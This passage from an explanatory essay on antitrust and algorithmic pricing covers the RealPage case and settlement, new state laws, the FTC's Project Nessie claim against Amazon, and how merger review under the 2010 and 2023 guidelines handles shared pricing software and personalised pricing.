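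### Rents, and the new state laws

The largest dispute over shared software concerns RealPage, which recommends rents to landlords and which the DOJ sued in August 2024. According to the complaint, as Sethi summarises it, landlords who rejected a recommendation had to give a business reason, which a RealPage adviser then reviewed. More than 85% of the rents landlords charged were within 5% of the recommendation. One executive said that the more landlords signed up, the easier it was for them to "move in unison versus against each other".

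In November 2025, RealPage and the DOJ proposed a settlement in which the company admitted no wrongdoing. RealPage would stop using competing landlords' private data to calculate a client's rents, and could train its software on such data only when it was at least a year old. More than two dozen landlords agreed to pay over $141 million in total to settle separate lawsuits by renters. Settlements like these change how the software works without a ruling on whether the old version was illegal. RealPage could also still recommend rents to competing landlords, as long as it did not use their current private data.

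Some states have gone further. California's AB 325, in force since January 2026, forbids using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of an agreement to restrain trade, and forbids pressuring another business into adopting the price that such an algorithm recommends. The law covers software that two or more people use and that draws on competitors' data, public or private. It also makes bringing a case easier, because plaintiffs no longer have to allege facts that tend to exclude the possibility that the firms acted independently. The law would do little about two sellers whose separate, self-taught programs settle on high prices, because neither uses a common algorithm.

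New York's law, in force since December 2025, applies only to residential rents. It targets software that gathers information from several landlords and recommends what each should charge. A landlord who follows such recommendations can be liable without having spoken to another landlord. RealPage sued in November 2025, arguing that the law violates the company's right to free speech.

### Section 5 and Project Nessie

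Section 5 of the FTC Act is another federal tool against high prices that arise without an agreement. It forbids "unfair methods of competition" as well as the deceptive practices at issue in personalised pricing, and it does not always require an agreement. At Oxford, McSweeny did not mention the ban on unfair methods and proposed only a possible change in how enforcers judge mergers. Five months later, in an article with Brian O'Dea, *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing for Coordinated Effects Analysis* (2017), she wrote that Section 5 might be "the only current tool available" against individual instances of algorithmic collusion. Mazumdar's *Algorithmic Collusion* (2020), in the *Columbia Law Review*, proposed a framework for using Section 5 in this way.

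Only the FTC can enforce Section 5 of the FTC Act, but Sethi notes that private plaintiffs were the first to bring most of the lawsuits over algorithmic collusion. Courts have also refused to let the FTC punish parallel pricing alone. In a 1984 case about makers of petrol additives, an appeal court required further evidence of wrongdoing, such as an anticompetitive purpose or the lack of a legitimate business reason.

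The FTC took this approach against Amazon. Himes and Song (2023) cite a report that Amazon made more than 2.5 million price changes a day in December 2013, while Walmart made 54,633 in all of November. The complaint describes an Amazon algorithm called Project Nessie, which predicted whether other online shops would follow a price increase. If it predicted that they would, Amazon raised its price, and if they then didn't follow, the algorithm reversed the increase. The FTC says that this earned Amazon more than $1 billion between 2016 and 2018, and that the company switched Nessie off when it expected more scrutiny from regulators. Amazon has said that Nessie was meant to stop its price matching from producing unsustainably low prices.

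Nessie's pricing closely resembles that of the petrol station owner with the ladder, who also raised his price to see whether anyone would follow. Ohlhausen was confident that he had broken no law. In September 2024 a federal judge allowed the FTC's claim about Nessie to proceed. According to Sethi, the judge treated Nessie as single-firm conduct, which Section 5 can reach only if the FTC shows an anticompetitive purpose. The ruling gives some support to McSweeny and O'Dea, but it would help much less against a firm that told a learning program to maximise profit without knowing how it would do so.

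### Could Section 1 already be enough?

The American Antitrust Institute wrote in late 2025 that there was still no consensus on whether existing law covers programs that learn to collude by themselves. Sethi, an economic analyst, argues that it does. Courts have long accepted that an illegal agreement can be "tacit", even though tacit collusion is legal. In his account, courts tolerate tacit collusion to avoid mistakes, since parallel prices may have an innocent cause and any order to stop them would do more harm than good. If neither problem arises, he thinks courts should treat the conduct as a tacit agreement under Section 1.

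In his view, algorithms remove both problems. Experts can read a program's code and look for rules that tie its price to a rival's, whereas a court cannot read a petrol station owner's mind. If the program taught itself, experts can run it in a simulated market and see whether it learns to reward high prices and punish low ones. If competitors share a vendor, experts can check whether the vendor's customers charge higher average prices as more competitors sign up, much as the German petrol study compared markets where one or both stations had adopted the software. The court could then ban the harmful feature and let the firm keep the rest of its program.

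The test for shared vendors is the most promising, since it relies on an effect on prices that a better forecast for one firm would not obviously produce. The remedy for separate programs is the weak point. If one kettle shop's program matches every price its rival sets, the rival has less reason to cut its price, but when it does go down to $29, customers at both shops pay $29. Matching a competitor's discount is ordinary competition, and the code is the same whether it discourages a price cut or passes one on to customers.

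Sethi would answer that the shop can get the benefits of pricing software without the collusive rule. But what a customer will pay for a kettle depends partly on what the shop across the street charges, so a program that didn't use that price would set prices less well. Customers might not pay less either. The programs in Hansen, Misra and Pai's simulations didn't use competitors' prices, and the prices they set still sometimes settled above the competitive level.

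## Merger review and technical staff: what she asked enforcers to change

Suppose a third shop opens on the kettle shops' street and always charges $25. The other two cannot keep charging $30 for long. If one of them buys the new shop and raises its price, every kettle on the street may soon cost $30 without any agreement. A court could simply have forbidden the purchase before the sale, but it has no workable order to make once prices have risen this way.

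US merger law covers deals that may substantially lessen competition, so enforcers do not have to prove an agreement on prices. As Iacobucci (2024) explains in *Algorithmic Pricing, Anticompetitive Counterfactuals, and Antitrust Law*, antitrust law relies on merger review to keep markets from becoming concentrated enough for tacit collusion. This is probably why McSweeny's only suggestion at Oxford for tougher enforcement concerned coordinated effects.

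### Coordinated effects under the 2010 guidelines

In section 7 of the 2010 merger guidelines, the DOJ and the FTC said they would probably challenge a merger over coordinated effects if it met three conditions. The merger would significantly raise concentration and leave the market at least moderately concentrated, the market looked vulnerable to coordination, and the agencies had a credible reason to think the merger would make it more vulnerable. Signs of vulnerability included few significant sellers, prices that rivals could see promptly, fast responses to price cuts, and similar products that customers could easily switch between. The agencies also worried about losing a maverick, a firm that disrupts the market to customers' benefit, like the $25 kettle shop.

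Software most clearly affects visibility and speed. It does not change the number of firms, but it may allow more of them to coordinate.

Algorithms may also make differences between firms less of a barrier to coordination. Merger reviewers usually worry less when competitors have very different costs, because such firms find it harder to settle on a price that suits them all. Gal and Rubinfeld (2023), in *The Impact of Algorithms and AI on Merger Policy*, argue that predictive software can help a firm understand competitors unlike itself, and they would give these differences less weight where firms use algorithms.

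Better information can also make collusion harder. Deng and Hernández, in *Algorithmic Pricing in Horizontal Merger Review* (2022), cite a model by Miklós-Thal and Tucker in which software predicts demand more accurately. Colluding firms can then tailor their prices to demand, but each also knows when cheating would be most profitable. On an ordinary day with 100 customers, a kettle shop that cuts its price to $29 earns $900 instead of $500, a gain of $400. On a day with 300 customers, it earns $2,700 instead of $1,500, a gain of $1,200.

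### Ten firms and one vendor

The agencies measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the firms' market shares. A monopoly scores 10,000. Ten firms with 10% each score 1,000. If two of them merge, the market has one firm with 20% and eight with 10%, and the index rises to 400 + 800 = 1,200.

According to Mondaq's *US Antitrust Agencies Issue Revised Horizontal Merger Guidelines*, the 2010 guidelines classed a market as unconcentrated if its Herfindahl-Hirschman index was below 1,500, and the agencies ordinarily did not analyze a merger there further. They presumed harm only if the index ended above 2,500 and rose by more than 200, according to Cooley's *US Antitrust Authorities Issue New Merger Guidelines*. In 2023 the agencies returned to the stricter pre-2010 thresholds of 1,800 and 100. They also began to presume harm if the merged firm's share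 exceeds 30% and the index rises by more than 100. The ten-firm merger would not be presumed harmful under either the 2010 or the 2023 guidelines.

Suppose nine of the ten firms get their prices from the same vendor's software, and one of the nine buys the tenth and moves it onto that software. The index rises from 1,000 to 1,200, as it would if two of the vendor's existing customers merged. But only this purchase removes the last seller that sets its prices separately. Deng and Hernández pointed out this possibility, though without numbers.

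How much the change matters depends on what the vendor does. If it sets prices to maximise its customers' joint profit, the nine firms are in effect one seller with 90% of the market, and the index is 8,200 before the merger and 10,000 after it. If it only gives each firm a better forecast, the ordinary figures may be about right. A reviewer has to find out what data the program uses and what it is designed to maximise.

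Deng and Hernández describe a model by the economist Joseph Harrington in which, under certain conditions, a shared algorithm from an outside vendor does not reduce competition, although it makes prices follow demand more closely. This is probably because the vendor has to persuade each firm to buy, and a program that kept prices high for everyone would also benefit firms that had not paid for it. Consumers are still worse off in the model because the software is better at charging more when demand is strong.

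Harrington (2024) has since developed a test much like the one Sethi proposes for shared vendors. In this test, adopters' average price rises with the number of adopters only if they coordinated their decisions to adopt the program. By this reasoning, a tenth firm's switch to the vendor's software does the most damage if the other nine are already acting together. But in the model by Jo and colleagues, consumers can lose even without such coordination. Deng and Hernández concluded that the question needed more research.

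### What "stepping up our aggressiveness" could mean

McSweeny did not say what tougher review would involve. Gal and Rubinfeld would lower the concentration thresholds when the risk of algorithmic coordination is high. They argue that the current thresholds assume coordination is unlikely in markets with four or more firms, and that software may make that assumption wrong.

Lower thresholds would be a crude way to deal with the ten-firm case. The agencies would have to presume harm in a market that still has nine sellers, and that presumption would also cover many harmless mergers. Iacobucci describes two more precise ideas from Gal and Rubinfeld. Reviewers could ask whether a merger gives a firm data that would help it sustain coordination, or whether it would spread a particularly powerful pricing tool. They could also ask which vendor each firm in the market uses, which would distinguish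 the purchase of the independent firm from a merger of two existing customers.

Even with good answers, the agencies would struggle to quantify the harm. For unilateral effects, economists can estimate how much the merged firm would gain from raising its prices. Deng and Hernández explain that there is no common procedure like this for coordinated effects, because the theory of collusion does not predict a single outcome. Kettle shops that watch each other might settle at $30, at $26 or back at $20. Reviewers therefore examine the market's features and judge whether the merger makes collusion easier. Being more aggressive would mean acting on that judgement in more doubtful cases, with a greater risk of blocking harmless deals.

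### Customers without cars

Brown and MacKay (2019), in *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, showed that simple programs that respond to rivals' prices can increase a merger's effect on prices even if the remaining firms don't collude. McSweeny discussed another unilateral effect in her article with Brian O'Dea, which connected merger review with her concern about price discrimination.

Deng and Hernández retell the article's main example. Five retailers sell the same product, three from shops within driving distance and two online. Customers with cars can choose among all five, but customers without cars can realistically use only the two online sellers. If those two merge, the number of sellers falls from five to four for customers with cars and from two to one for those without.

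The merger is dangerous for customers without cars only if the online seller can tell who they are. If it has to charge everyone the same price, a large increase would drive away customers with cars, and the risk of losing them protects those without. An algorithm that can use other data to guess who owns a car removes this protection.

Market-wide concentration figures could easily obscure the problem. Suppose the only two online retailers each have 5% of total sales. Their merger would create a monopoly for customers without cars, but it would add only 50 points to the concentration index for the whole market, too few for a presumption under either version of the guidelines. In *The Implications of Algorithmic Pricing for Coordinated Effects Analysis*, McSweeny and O'Dea suggested that the agencies might even define separate markets for politically liberal and politically conservative customers,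 if sellers charged them different prices.

They acknowledged that this would take more work from both the government and the merging firms, and that some of the markets might be very small. It would also make a given merger more likely to harm consumers in at least one market. Deng and Hernández calculate that four facts about each customer, with three possible values each, would give 81 groups. They add that many groups would probably be willing to pay similar amounts, so a seller might have reason to treat the 81 as only three. The DOJ has handled large numbers of markets before, including more than 50 when Waste Management bought a competitor.

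In November 2018, after leaving the FTC, McSweeny noted a tension between her two concerns. She wrote in *Antitrust enforcers need reinforcements to keep pace with algorithms* that collusion is unlikely if prices are truly personal, because firms can hardly punish a competitor for a discount they cannot identify. As a program gets better at charging each customer a different price, a reviewer should worry more about customers like those without cars and less about coordination.

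### The 2023 guidelines

The 2010 merger guidelines did not mention pricing algorithms. In the 2023 version, the agencies wrote that software for tracking or predicting competitors' prices can make a market easier to observe, and that algorithmic pricing makes strong or rapid responses to a price cut more likely. Gal and Rubinfeld had asked for something similar in their comment to the agencies, *Revising the U.S. DOJ-FTC Horizontal Merger Guidelines*.

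However, the agencies made pricing software a secondary factor. Their primary factors are a highly concentrated market, past attempts to coordinate and the loss of a maverick. Any one of these may be enough for them to conclude that a merger increases the risk of coordination. The independent firm in the ten-firm example would therefore matter most if it had been undercutting the others, since setting its prices without the vendor might not be enough to make it a maverick.

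Iacobucci questions the weight the agencies give to past coordination. He argues that if firms already charge monopoly prices, a merger cannot make prices much worse. He accepts that past coordination is still a good warning today, because it may break down if the firms stay separate, and because prices may have further to rise. An increase from an already high price is also more wasteful. If the price of a kettle that costs $20 to supply rises from $20 to $21, a customer who values it at $20.50 no longer buys it, and 50 cents of benefit is lost. If the price rises from $30 to $31, a customer who values it at $30.50 no longer buys it, and the loss is $10.50.

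Iacobucci expects these reasons for stricter merger review to weaken as pricing software improves. If the software eventually produces stable monopoly prices whether or not firms merge, blocking mergers will only prevent savings. He therefore supports stricter review now and more lenient review later. The case for later leniency depends on the number of competitors eventually having little effect on prices, and the evidence for that is thin because most experiments have had only two sellers. Iacobucci himself makes exceptions for markets with sealed bids and for firms with very different costs.

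The guidelines stayed in effect after the change of administration. In a February 2025 memo to staff, the Republican FTC chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called them largely a restatement of earlier versions and of case law, and kept them until the agencies adopt revisions. They were still in effect in June 2026, according to Burns's *Real Estate Merger Poised to Create Several Local Apartment Monopolies* (2026). The two agencies are also considering new guidance on collaboration between competitors, and in February 2026 they asked for comments on subjects including algorithmic pricing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Developments at the US Antitrust Enforcement Agencies* (2026).

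### Two mergers in the rental market

A merger that raised McSweeny's concern was already under way when she spoke. Early in 2017, RealPage announced that it would buy Lease Rent Options (LRO), a competing program for setting rents, from Rainmaker. The DOJ reviewed the purchase and allowed it. ProPublica reported in 2022 that some DOJ staff had raised concerns about the deal and that political appointees had overruled them.

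The purchase did not change any landlord's share of the rental market, so the concentration index for apartments stayed the same. But landlords who had chosen different vendors now had the same one. According to the property news outlet Bisnow, AvalonBay, a large landlord, signed its first LRO contract in March 2017, just after the announcement. Renters who later sued said that AvalonBay insisted on contract terms to prevent the software from leading to information sharing and price setting. If so, at least one customer saw the antitrust risk of shared software at about the time McSweeny was describing it.

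The Department of Justice had a chance to keep the two vendors separate when it reviewed RealPage's purchase. It later sued RealPage, accusing it of helping landlords align their rents and of monopolising, or trying to monopolise, the market for this kind of software. However, RealPage could own both programs without running them on the same data, and nobody can know what rents would have been if the department had blocked the deal.

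In 2026 AvalonBay merged with another large landlord, Equity Residential. The combined company, Vivmark Residential, has more than 184,000 apartments, according to Goodwin (2026), a law firm that advised AvalonBay. Both landlords had faced claims over RealPage. Burns reports that Equity Residential agreed in May to pay $56 million to settle a lawsuit by renters, without admitting wrongdoing, and to stop sharing private pricing data with RealPage. AvalonBay still faced a case brought by the attorney general of Washington, D.C., and the Maryland Attorney General (2025) had also sued it.

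Under the 2023 guidelines, evidence that the two landlords had coordinated before would have counted heavily against the merger. But federal rules don't require companies to notify the agencies before most purchases of rental property, and Equity Residential's president told analysts that the deal would not face an antitrust review. Renee Tapp, who studies the rental market at the University of North Carolina, examined 25 local areas where both companies operated and found that the merged company would have more than 30% of the market in seven of them. Equity Residential replied that the two companies together had less than 2% of the rental units in the markets they shared.

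Massachusetts did review the merger. The state Attorney General's Office announced in *AG Campbell Secures Settlement With Merging Real Estate Investment Trusts* (2026) that the companies would sell two buildings in downtown Boston. The office feared that less competition would raise rents in mid-rise and high-rise blocks there. The buildings contain 444 apartments, according to *Vivmark Sold 444 Emerson Place Units and Kept 16,161*, an article by the local property broker BMN Boston.

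The attorney general's announcement did not list pricing software as a concern about the merger. The most relevant provision bars the companies from sharing sensitive information or coordinating rents with the two buildings before the sale. BMN Boston interprets this as applying the theory of the RealPage cases within one company. That probably reads too much into the provision, since agencies commonly require merging firms to run a business separately until they sell it, whether or not anyone uses an algorithm. The provision also doesn't stop Vivmark from using one pricing program for all the apartments it keeps.

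According to Burns, the agencies are considering ending the exemption for rental property, among other changes. They asked for public comment on a replacement for their new merger notification form after a Texas federal judge struck it down early in 2026, as Koenig (2026) reported in *After Overhaul Nixed, FTC, DOJ Mull New Merger Rulemaking*.

### Technologists at the FTC

Reviewers who ask about a company's pricing software also need staff who can understand the answers. At Oxford, McSweeny pointed to the FTC's Office of Technology Research and Investigation, which the agency set up in 2015. She predicted that technologists would play a growing part in cases about pricing algorithms.

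Her 2018 essay was more critical. The office belonged to the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection, and she took this as a sign that most of its work had little to do with competition. She proposed a fully staffed, independent office for the agency's chief technologist, or even a Bureau of Technology alongside the existing bureaus. Competition authorities abroad were already moving in this direction. Brazil's had a technology lab, and Margrethe Vestager, then the European Union's competition commissioner, had suggested that her department build its own algorithms to look for collusion.

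The FTC came close to McSweeny's proposal in February 2023, when it opened a separate Office of Technology to support its competition and consumer-protection work. The 2026 inquiry into personalised pricing requires technical skills of this kind.

Deng and Hernández describe how technical staff could help in a merger case. If one merging company's pricing program takes the other's prices into account, economists could remove the other company from the program's inputs and see whether it recommends a higher price. A large increase would suggest that competition between the two had been keeping prices down.

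The test works best if the program was trained on data from many local markets, including some where the other company was absent. It is less useful if managers often ignore the program's recommendations. It measures only unilateral effects, which economists can already quantify. To study coordinated effects in the same way, the agency would need to run several competitors' programs against each other in a simulated market.
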